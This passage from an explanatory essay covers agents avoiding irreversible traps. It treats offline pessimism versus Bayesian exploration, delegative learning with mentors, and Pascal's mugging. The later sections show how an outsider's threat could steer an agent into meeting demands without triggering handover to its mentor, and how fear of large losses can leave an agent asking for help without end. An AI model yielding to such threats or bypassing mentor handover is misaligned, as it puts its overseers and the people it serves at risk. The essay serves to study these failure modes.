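|---|---|
| Largest regret over all bandits with the same number of records per arm | All three are optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Regret in each bandit, relative to the best that any rule with a good worst case achieves there | No rule is optimal, and each does arbitrarily worse than the best in some bandit |
| Regret in each bandit, relative to the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value | The pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, and the other two are not |

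The third criterion favours pessimism because it allows a large regret when the recorded data contain little information about the best arm. A designer who worries about missing a good action that the data don't include has no reason to make that allowance.

According to Xiao and colleagues, pessimism works well if the record covers at least one good arm thoroughly, and optimism works well if it covers all the bad arms thoroughly, because a high estimate for a neglected arm is then likely to be right. The second condition is harder to meet. If the record thoroughly covers five of ten arms, chosen at random, pessimism has the better regret bound in at least 99.6% of cases. In simulations, pessimism won more often as the number of arms increased, although optimism won when the record had neglected the best arms.

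If a random policy made the record, a missing action is no evidence that the action is dangerous. But real records are seldom random in this way. If experienced drivers made the robot's record, they may have avoided the bridge because they knew it was rotten, which is a further reason for caution.

### A bandit with one unrecorded arm

A Bayesian agent can treat gaps in the recorded data as uncertainty about which environment it is in. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also takes this approach. The agent maximises expected reward without penalising untried actions, and it remembers what happens after deployment so that it can adapt.

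Ni and colleagues first tested this idea on a two-armed bandit. The record contained 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which paid 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and no pulls of the second. They trained an ensemble of reward models on this record. The models agreed closely about the first arm, but their predictions for the second varied about ten times as much, with some above 0.5 and some below.

With a large enough λ, the penalised agent always pulled the first arm. The Bayesian agent had been trained on bandits drawn from the ensemble and had learned to try the second arm briefly before committing to one. Ni and colleagues then ran both agents for 100 pulls at a time, with the second arm's chance of giving a reward set to 1%, 30%, 55%, 70% or 99%. The Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the penalised one when the second arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

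Exploring was a good bet because the possible loss was much smaller than the possible gain. The first arm would earn 50 on average in 100 pulls. Spending ten of those pulls on an arm that pays 1% of the time reduces that total by 4.9 on average, while switching early to an arm that pays 99% of the time increases it by almost 49.

Ni and colleagues also construct a bandit and prove that the Bayes-optimal policy can outperform the worst-case policy on it by a definite margin. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and it assumes that the Bayesian agent gives the true environment positive weight.

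### Results on larger tasks

The full algorithm, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 models. For each practice run, it picks one of these models and a starting point from the record, then lets the agent act in that model until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level in the record. The algorithm uses disagreement to determine when a run ends, but never to reduce the reward.

These practice runs have to be long. The agent estimates an action's value by summing the predicted rewards over *H* steps and adding γᴴ times its estimate of everything that follows. That last estimate is the most likely to be too high, and longer runs give it less weight. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but less than 8% after 256. NEUBAY's runs often lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried lowering the disagreement limit to the 90th percentile of the record, which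 cut most runs to ten steps or fewer. The agent then severely overestimated values and scored close to zero on 16 datasets. Removing the penalty therefore works only if something else controls overestimation.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from two standard collections, D4RL and NeoRL, in which simulated robots run, handle objects or find their way through mazes. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert one. NEUBAY had the best average score yet on seven datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. They consider it on par with leading conservative methods overall, but in every group of tasks its average was below that of the best conservative method that uses a learned model. The gap was small for D4RL's running robots (80.1 against 83.6) and large in the mazes (28.8 against 64.9).

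The quality of the record made a large difference:

| Type of record | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random actions | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Conservative methods had the advantage on narrow records, but adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. On D4RL's running tasks, a light penalty (λ = 0.2) left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, while a heavy one (λ = 5) reduced it to 57.4. For a one-legged hopping robot with a medium-quality record, the light penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. For a two-legged walker with a random record, the heavy penalty reduced the score from 34.1 to 0. Penalties also lowered scores in the mazes, even though most of the records there were narrow.

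The designer therefore has to choose λ for each dataset. Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's other settings by checking how well the trained agents performed in the true environment, as is common in this field. A designer who fears a trap can't do that, because the agent could fall into the trap during the check.

### What the benchmarks leave open about traps

In these tests, the agent can recover from trying a bad action. In the bandit, a bad pull loses at most one reward out of a hundred. When the hopping or walking robot falls, the run ends and the robot loses the rest of that run's reward, but it starts the next run upright. The agent is also given the rule for when a run ends, so it doesn't have to infer from the recorded data what counts as a fall.

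Suppose instead that a single pull of the unrecorded arm might lose the agent 1,000. If the arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 is otherwise equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even an agent that learned this chance at once would gain only 12.5 on average over 100 pulls. So trying the arm is a mistake if the loss has a probability above about 1.2%. But the record contains only rewards of 0 and 1, so the share of models that predict a loss of 1,000 depends on how neural networks extrapolate. Nothing in NEUBAY's results suggests that this share would match the real risk. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

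A heavy penalty would prevent this loss, but it would also keep the agent away from a harmless arm that pays 99% of the time. The penalty protects much less against the dangers of actions that the record covers well. If each crossing of a bridge has a 1% risk of disaster, a record of 100 crossings can easily include no accident. The models may then all predict that the bridge is safe, which leaves almost no disagreement to penalise.

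## Asking for help instead of testing the feared action

An offline agent can learn only from the situations its record covers, but an agent with a mentor can ask about an action it fears. The answer gives it evidence that it could not get by avoiding the action, or get safely by trying it.

### Evidence from a mentor's choices

Suppose the robot has the 60/40 prior and a mentor who can tell whether the bridge is sound. The mentor crosses on 10% of trips if the bridge is sound and never crosses if it is rotten. When the mentor drives onto the bridge, the probability of "rotten" drops to zero, before the mentor reaches the other side. Each time the mentor takes the road instead, the ratio of "sound" to "rotten" shrinks by a tenth. After ten such trips in a row, the probability that the bridge is sound falls from 60% to about 34%.

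The robot's own trips by road left that ratio unchanged because the robot would have made them in either world, whereas the mentor's choices depend on which world it is. In Kosoy's pair of environments, where one action is safe and the other is a trap, a mentor who knows which is which can show the agent by acting once.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and the agent in Golden Handcuffs also hand control to mentors, but their safety depends on how pessimistic the designer makes them. Other proposals get most of their safety from the mentor.

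### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy developed this idea into *delegative reinforcement learning*. In each round, the agent either acts itself or lets a mentor act, in which case it sees the mentor's action and the state that follows. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing a Markov decision process with finitely many states and how the mentor behaves in it.

The mentor must never take an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumed a better mentor, whose most likely action was always the optimal one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this requirement for agents that can observe their own rewards. In a bandit without traps, a mentor that picks at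 random meets the weaker conditions, so an agent that always delegated could do badly.

The agent uses posterior sampling, with a check before each action:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on its list. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates.
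3. It updates its probabilities and deletes any hypothesis that has fallen below a cut-off η.

When the robot draws "sound", its plan is to cross the bridge. The mentor would never cross if "rotten" were true, so the robot lets the mentor choose instead. With η = 1%, the robot stops asking once the mentor has crossed, or once the mentor has taken the road 48 times, at which point the robot deletes "sound". If the bridge is sound, the chance that the robot makes the mistake of deleting "sound" is about 0.6%.

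The agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's response reduces the agent's uncertainty, on average by at least an amount roughly proportional to η × ε. Since the agent starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, it can expect to delegate only a limited number of times.

A higher cut-off means fewer questions but more risk. The chance of deleting the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 9% for ten hypotheses and a 1% cut-off, and an agent that has deleted the truth may walk into a trap. Kosoy therefore lowers η as the agent's horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), grows. The resulting bound on regret, as a share of the maximum value, is

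C × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

while the number of delegations grows like 1 ÷ (1 − γ)^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long reduces the regret bound to a tenth and requires about ten times as many delegations, which is a much smaller share of the agent's decisions.

The factor C grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound falls below 1 only for horizons longer than about 28 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and recoverable mistakes do almost no harm.

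### Why a few questions may not be enough

Kosoy's agent has to compute probabilities for a finite list of hypotheses, but the agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) has no prior over environments. In each round it sees an input, such as the level of a river, and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

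Plaut and colleagues require the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of surviving every round to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. Ordinary sublinear regret, which only requires the average risk per round to shrink towards zero, is not enough because small risks accumulate over many rounds.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which carry over to similar inputs under an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, using the mentor's answer for one input on another raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs.

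Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can't safely stop asking for help. For any algorithm that asks in a share of rounds shrinking to zero, there are cases where the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 1 even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In an example of their construction, the river level varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the robot must choose between two bridges. The scale is divided into 10,000 equal bands. In each band one bridge is completely safe, but which one changes from band to band without any pattern. The other bridge's risk rises from zero at the edges of the band to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000.

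A robot that asks 1,000 questions in a million trips learns about at most 1,000 bands. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 trips over the wrong bridge. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

Asking one question per band would save this robot, but for any robot that asks more questions there is a similar case with more bands. The number of bands has to stay well below the number of trips, because narrower bands also make the wrong bridge less dangerous. With a million bands, the robot that asked 1,000 questions would have an 88% chance of surviving. Only an agent that keeps asking on some fixed share of its trips can avoid this result.

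### Mentors whose rules can be learned

The mentor in this example follows a rule with thousands of arbitrary switches. The agent's prospects are much better if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if a learner who is told the right answer after every round can always keep its mistakes to a limited number. If the inputs aren't too concentrated on a few values, more classes qualify, including rules of the form "cross when the river is below a certain level".

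For such classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which the extra chance of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both shrink to zero. The algorithm uses a standard learning method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent gets this feedback by asking the mentor at random moments and whenever an input is unfamiliar.

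Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. The agent needs both, because a single mistake could be fatal, and many small mistakes could add up to a catastrophe.

The designer has to trust the mentor, the class of policies and the measure of similarity, but does not have to choose a weight for catastrophe.

### Irreversible dynamics and familiar states

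In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and its performance is compared with the mentor's on the same inputs. A year later, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible moves and infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn reward. In this setting, they compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so a robot at the bottom of the river keeps adding to its regret for as long as the mentor would have been earning reward.

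To decide whether a state is familiar, the agent first uses its learning method to select a candidate action. It then looks for the most similar state in which the mentor took *that same action* when asked. If the candidate is a crossing, for example, days on which the mentor took the road don't count, however similar they are. If the distance between that state and the current one exceeds a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it. Otherwise it takes the candidate action.

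The proof treats any diversion from where the mentor's action would have led as a possible catastrophe. If the total chance of a diversion over T steps is *p*, the agent loses at most about p × T in reward, because the reward per step is at most 1. As *p* shrinks to zero, so does the average loss per step.

This guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Kosoy's agent can do much better than a mediocre mentor, because it learns which of the mentor's actions are best.

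### Questions against remaining risk

Suppose the robot will make a million trips. Its mentor crosses the bridge when the river is below a certain level and takes the road otherwise, and the robot knows that this level is one of eight candidates. On each trip it proposes the action that is correct under most of the remaining candidates. Whenever the mentor corrects it, the robot can rule out at least half of those candidates, so it can be corrected at most three times. If the robot asks the mentor on a random 1% of trips, it makes at most 300 mistaken proposals on average.

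Suppose also that using the mentor's choice from a day when the river level differed by *x* adds at most *x* to the chance of catastrophe. With a familiarity threshold of 0.001, each mistake on a familiar day adds at most 0.1 percentage points, so all 300 mistakes together add at most 30 percentage points.

The random checks take 10,000 questions. The robot may also ask up to 300 questions on unfamiliar days when its proposal is wrong. When its proposal is right, each question about an action must be more than 0.001 away from the earlier ones about that action, which leaves room for at most 1,000 per action on a scale from 0 to 1. The total is at most 12,300. Other settings give these limits:

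| Random checks | Familiarity threshold | Questions, at most | Added risk of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,500 | no useful limit |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 12,300 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,300 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | about 120,000 | 0.3% |

These are worst-case limits on averages. If river levels varied widely and the eight candidates were well spread out, a few dozen questions would probably identify the rule.

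The number of questions rises steeply as the mentor considers more things. If the mentor also considers the wind and the load, a threshold of 0.001 allows about a billion questions per action, so the robot might ask on all of its million trips. In the general bound by Plaut and colleagues, the share of steps with a question over *T* steps falls like T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a state. Ignoring constants, that is 3% of a million steps for one measurement and 53% for ten. With ten measurements, it would take about 10²² steps for the share to fall to 10%.

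Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions the agent asks. They acknowledge that their agent needs a perfect test of how similar two states are, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

### What a mentor cannot supply

An agent can't learn where the traps are from a mentor who doesn't know. The main theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the mentor in some sense knows the true environment. Kosoy also considers a mentor who only has beliefs about it. If the agent expects those beliefs to be well calibrated, it comes to act as well as it could, judged by the mentor's beliefs. The agent then gets the weight it gives to catastrophe from the mentor, and that weight may be wrong.

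Suppose the mentor crosses a sound bridge on 10% of trips and a rotten one on 1%. If the robot sees the mentor set out, its probability of rot falls from 40% to about 6%. When a fall only means earning nothing, the break-even weight is 30%, so the robot can follow. But if L = 999 and the road is worth 0.5, the break-even weight is 0.05%, and 6% is far too high. Even a safe arrival would not settle the question if the damage took a week to show. A robot that wrongly assumes its mentor never errs would reduce the probability to zero in every case.

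The guarantee in the 2024 paper also offers no protection if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

Because Kosoy requires that the mentor never lower the attainable reward, the guarantee doesn't cover an emergency that only the agent could solve. If a flood is slowly undermining the robot's depot, for example, every delay lowers that reward, so the mentor must already know how to respond.

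An overcautious mentor causes a different problem. Suppose the mentor never crosses a sound bridge, but Kosoy's agent assumes a 10% chance per trip that it would. After 48 trips by road, the agent has what it takes as strong evidence of rot, and it gives up 0.3 per trip from then on. Assuming a 0.1% chance instead would only delay this conclusion to about 5,000 trips. The agents of Plaut and colleagues would also learn to take the road, but they would have no regret, because their regret is measured against the mentor's performance. The same happens with any valuable action that no mentor would try.

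Asking also takes up the mentor's time. Suppose the robot has 1,000 trips left and each question takes time worth 5 units of reward. With the 60/40 prior and the well-informed mentor, the first question has a 6% chance of revealing that the bridge is sound. That discovery would be worth about 300 units, so the question is worth about 18. Each time the mentor takes the road, the next question is worth less, and the robot should stop asking after about 20 questions. If the bridge is sound, the robot has about a one in eight chance of stopping before the mentor has crossed.

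Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. A learned imitation of the mentor would be easier to consult, but Cohen and colleagues found that imitations can be unreliable in new situations, where the agent most needs help.

### When the agent never stops asking

An agent that asks about everything can do no better than its mentor. In Kosoy's example, one action leads into a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. A mentor who avoids the trap but chooses almost evenly between the other two earns about half the attainable reward. An agent that always delegates to this mentor earns the same, minus the reward it loses by asking, while one that learns from the mentor's choices can earn nearly all of the attainable reward.

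If the mentor is unavailable, an agent that won't act without an answer does nothing, but acting alone may be worse. Liaw and Plaut prove that if situations can be unfamiliar enough, an agent that always acts in its first round can have infinite expected regret.

An agent can also keep asking for help because it fears a large loss. In the discussion below Kosoy's essay, a reader asks whether an agent would always prefer to ask for help if an action had any chance of infinitely negative value. Kosoy replies that the framework has no infinite losses, so the agent can accept a small enough risk of a trap.

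A very large finite loss can have nearly the same effect. With γ = 0.99 and L = 999, a fall reduces total reward by about 100,000 units. If each question reduces reward by 5 units and the mentor would reliably prevent the fall, the robot should keep asking until the risk is below 1 in 20,000. With L = one million, it should keep asking until the risk is below 1 in 20 million. If the mentor's answers reveal little about new situations, the risk may never get that low.

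A designer can detect this kind of paralysis by recording the agent's own choice before the mentor answers each question. If the agent keeps asking about the same share of its decisions even though the mentor almost always agrees with it, the familiarity threshold may be too strict or the feared loss too large. But agreement alone doesn't show that the agent can safely stop asking. After 3,000 agreements in a row, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, if each disagreement would have been a fall into the river, a robot acting alone would have a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 trips.

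## When someone else describes the disaster

A mentor can tell an agent about dangers it has no safe way to test, but so can anyone else who can send it a message, including people who want something from it. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy the robot's depot unless it hands over a parcel. If the robot obeys, it never finds out whether he would have done it, so its belief in the threat lasts for the same reason as its fear of the footbridge. Whoever writes an agent's dogmatic prior can choose what the agent does, and an outsider may get some of the same control by making a single claim.

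### Pascal's mugging

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme case in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says our universe is a simulation. He threatens to use powers from outside it to create and kill an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is enough reason to believe in God, although the mugger's stakes are finite.

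Suppose that paying lowers the victim's probability of the disaster by *q*, that the disaster would do harm *U*, and that paying costs *c*. A victim who minimises expected loss pays if

q × U > c.

The mugger may have little influence over *q*, but he can make *U* as large as he likes by naming a bigger number. The victim is safe only if *q* shrinks at least as fast as *U* grows. A prior that favours simple hypotheses doesn't ensure this, because some enormous numbers are very easy to describe. Yudkowsky's mugger uses the number 3↑↑↑↑3. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is already a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

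Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013 in *Pascal's Muggle*, using smaller numbers to show where the usual penalty for complexity fails. If 10¹⁰⁰ lives are at stake and the mugger's story takes 332 bits to describe, its prior probability is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the expected stakes are about one life. If the number of lives is instead 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, the mugger can still name it in one short sentence, but the story would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe to keep the expected stakes near one life.

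An agent with unlimited stakes faces this difficulty even when nobody makes a threat. It has to add up utilities, weighted by probability, over all its hypotheses. If the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum doesn't converge, and the agent has no expected utility to maximise.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer. The mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet, whose contents Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep the promise. The expected gain is therefore 100 days minus the one day the wallet's contents are worth, so Pascal hands it over. Yudkowsky objects that these stakes are too small to cause the problem he meant, because he would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers.

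### Putting a limit on the stakes

If there is a fixed limit on how bad an outcome can be, the mugger can't make up for the victim's disbelief by naming a bigger number. Agents whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 have such a limit, and in Golden Handcuffs the limit is *L*. The size of the limit determines how well it protects the agent.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that the things people care about have such limits. Additional years of suffering, for example, don't seem less bad because there have already been many. A limit on total value can also make decisions depend on events far away. If many good lives in remote galaxies had already brought the total close to the limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would add almost nothing.

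A designer can limit an agent's rewards without accepting that value itself is limited. But the agent will then treat all disasters at the bottom of its scale as equally bad, even if the designer thinks some are a thousand times worse than others.

### A probability that falls as the stakes rise

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for *q* to shrink in proportion to the claimed number of victims. If the fate of *N* people depends on one person's choice, very few of them can be in that person's position, so a randomly chosen person should have roughly a 1 in *N* chance of being in it. Multiplying this chance by the *N* lives at stake cancels out *N*, so the response of the person being mugged depends on the evidence and not on how many lives the mugger mentions.

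Suppose the mugger makes a fiery hole appear in the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability that he is telling the truth rises from about one in *N* to about a billion in *N*, so the expected stakes are about a billion lives whatever *N* is. Even without this evidence, the expected stakes would be about one life, which is worth far more than five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore combines Hanson's penalty with the usual penalty for complexity.

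This solution makes some claims impossible to believe. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros, which is far too little if *N* has 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. He imagines a physicist whose simple equations fit all the telescope data but imply that our descendants could create that many people. Someone who applied the penalty strictly would have to reject the equations. Evidence can overcome the penalty when the stakes are the size of the visible universe. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived could determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome.

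In 2013 Yudkowsky considered the combined penalty the best proposal available, but he left the problem open. If he saw the hole in the sky, he would question the prior that made it seem so improbable instead of just updating it.

The penalty also depends on the harm being spread over many people. In an online discussion of tactics against the mugging, one reader points out that the penalty doesn't apply if the mugger threatens to make a single person suffer with enormous intensity. Similarly, when an agent fears for its own reward, the loss of *L* would fall on the agent alone, so Hanson's argument gives it no reason to doubt the threat.

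### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, called it *Nicolausian discounting*. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, the robot would ignore any threat it considered less likely than that, however terrible.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the simple version fails because the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless detailed ways for those years to go, each with a probability below the cut-off. A cut-off on hypotheses has the same weakness, as the example of the bridge with ten separate ways to fail showed. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes further problems. Below the cut-off, the agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one,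 and between a bad outcome and a much worse one that is equally likely.

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better version, *tail discounting*, which avoids the problem of dividing outcomes. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. It sets aside the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of ε, does the same with the best, and averages the rest. It uses the extremes only to break ties. If ε is 1 in a million and the stranger's threat has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the robot keeps the parcel.

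The robot still has to apply this rule to whole plans, because small risks accumulate. If it judged each crossing of a bridge separately, it would ignore a risk below ε however often it crossed.

Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for ignoring tiny probabilities either still lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide some cases or produces circular preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the cut-off vary with the context leads to the same dilemma. A designer might accept circular preferences if the affected cases are rare, but someone who knows the cut-off could deliberately look for those cases.

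### The case for following tiny probabilities

Some philosophers think the alternatives are worse than the mugging. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems worth making, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working.

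Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has to accept one of three consequences:

- It recommends giving up a certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. They call this "reckless", which here means giving tiny probabilities too much influence, not overlooking traps.
- It sometimes lets an agent refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability, which they call "timid".
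- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same three options arise for harms. On a theory that is reckless about harms, many years of certain suffering are better than an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger number of years, which is how the mugger's victim reasons.

Their argument against timidity uses a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a winning ticket is changed to save 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the rest. That looks much better, since a winning ticket will probably save ten times as many lives and at worst one fewer. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory cannot rank this above the original raffle, although every change was an improvement.

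Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, also concludes that following tiny probabilities is more plausible than refusing to. One of the problems he lists with refusing is that an agent's rankings can depend on remote events the choice can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. According to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues that people who doubt this conclusion should prefer a middle position to the opposite view, one in which an agent's preferences are incomplete and rationality neither requires nor forbids following tiny probabilities.

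An agent that is uncertain who is right won't automatically arrive at a compromise. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if the agent handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes it reckless too.

These arguments are about what to do once the probabilities are fixed. They give a victim no reason to think that paying makes the disaster less likely, which the mugging also requires.

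### Opposite threats and a policy of refusing

The stranger might kill the people only if the victim pays. One reader of *Pascal's Mugging* argues that this possibility cancels out the threat to kill them if the victim refuses, and another replies that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky thinks nothing would make the two probabilities exactly equal. With unlimited stakes, even the smallest difference between them is enough to determine whether the victim should pay.

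When the stakes are limited, the robot can refuse if the probability of disaster is close to the same whether it refuses or complies. Suppose that *L* is one million and that handing over the parcel reduces the robot's long-run reward by 1%. Complying is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least about 1 in 100 million. If the robot puts that probability at 10 in 100 million when it refuses and 9.5 in 100 million when it complies, it keeps the parcel, because the difference is only 0.5 in 100 million.

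Another reply is that paying invites more threats. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* points out that if someone gives in to unfounded claims with big enough numbers, others will hear about it. For the robot with *L* = one million, suppose that each refusal raises the probability of disaster by 1 in 10 million. Refusing one threat has an expected loss of 0.1, ten times the loss from paying. But if robots that pay receive 50 threats and robots that refuse receive only one, a robot that pays loses 0.5 in total, compared with an expected loss of 0.1 for one that refuses.

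This policy helps the robot only if potential threateners know about it and care whether they will be paid. If the threats keep coming anyway, the robot loses ten times as much by refusing them all as it would by paying. Ignoring warnings has no such benefit, because a reputation for ignoring them doesn't make a rotten bridge safer. The agent therefore has to distinguish someone who would cause a disaster from someone who only reports it.

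*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* also points out that a commitment to ignore blackmail doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. On its face, his proposal is a trade that benefits both sides.

### What a threat does to each design

Ebtekar and Cohen don't discuss threats of this kind, and the thresholds below are a new calculation from the formulas for each design. Suppose the agent expects a value close to 1 if nothing goes wrong. A stranger says that unless it does X, it will receive −L forever. The agent believes this with probability *q*, and X costs *c*. Refusing is worth 1 − q(L + 1) and complying is worth 1 − c, so the agent complies if

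q > c ÷ (L + 1).

If the stranger instead says that disaster will come whatever the agent does, there is no demand to meet. The agent's best possible value is 1 − q(L + 1). Ebtekar and Cohen have their agent hand over to a mentor when this falls to −1, which happens when *q* reaches 2 ÷ (L + 1). For a demand that costs 1% of the agent's long-run reward, the two thresholds are:

| Loss scale L | Agent meets the demand above | Agent hands over after an unconditional claim at |
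|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | never |
| 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 500 million |

Someone who attaches a demand to a threat can therefore control the agent without causing it to call the mentor. The agent decides whether to hand over to the mentor based on the value of its best available policy, which stays high as long as the agent expects compliance to work. With *L* = one million, an agent that gives the threat a probability of 1 in 10 million would give up as much as 10% of its reward to comply. At 1 in a million, it would give up practically everything and still see no reason to call the mentor.

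If *L* is large enough, the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs limits this in two ways. First, the agent won't obey a demand for an easily recognised action that no mentor has ever taken, because it fears the new action more than the threat. The stranger can still get familiar things, such as parcels. Second, the arrival of the first threat is easy to describe, so the agent hands control to a mentor straight afterwards. If the mentor refuses and nothing happens, the agent gets evidence it would not have risked collecting itself. But the protection weakens as threats become common, and it may not apply at all to a threat that only a long program could recognise.

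Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent reacts differently because it ignores a model's probability once the model is in its set. A model in which the threat is real is sure to be in the set if its weight exceeds 1 − β. Refusing then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent gives in to any demand that leaves it a higher worst-case value. With β = 0.9999, a threat with a weight of 1 in 5,000 could make the agent give up 99% of its reward. The stranger can't get more by naming a worse disaster, because the agent's rewards can't go below zero. If the stranger claims the disaster will happen whatever the agent does, every policy has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor takes over.

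Both designs become easier to manipulate with threats as the designer makes them safer against unfamiliar actions. In the earlier example, the pessimistic agent's guarantee required a 1 − β of about 1 in 10 million. At that setting, a stranger is sure to get almost anything he wants if he can make the agent give his threat a weight of even 1 in 10 million.

A robust planner with a fixed ambiguity set assigns no probabilities, so a message can't make a threat more influential. The planner ignores the threat if the designer left it out of the set, and gives up a lot to guard against it if the designer included it. An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations would pass the message to its mentor, a person who may also believe the stranger.

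### Disasters that are probable on the evidence

This doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of pilots, who train for emergencies that few of them will ever face. Building collapses may be as rare as one per million buildings a year, but a country with ten million buildings would still have about ten a year on average. Inspectors can count them, find out why they happened and check whether a new rule reduces their number, so the evidence for this risk doesn't depend on anyone making a demand.

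High stakes don't make a probability low, and Yudkowsky regrets that people call any high-stakes appeal a "Pascal's mugging." But the evidence has to support both the danger and the claim that the requested action would affect it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that evidence can support one without the other. Its mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic, but the chance that buying the pint affects that future is still minuscule.

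Even a fairly probable disaster may not give an agent a reason to meet someone's demand. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models gave an average probability of 10.2% for such a catastrophe, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. An agent that believed this figure would still need evidence that meeting a particular demand lowers the probability.

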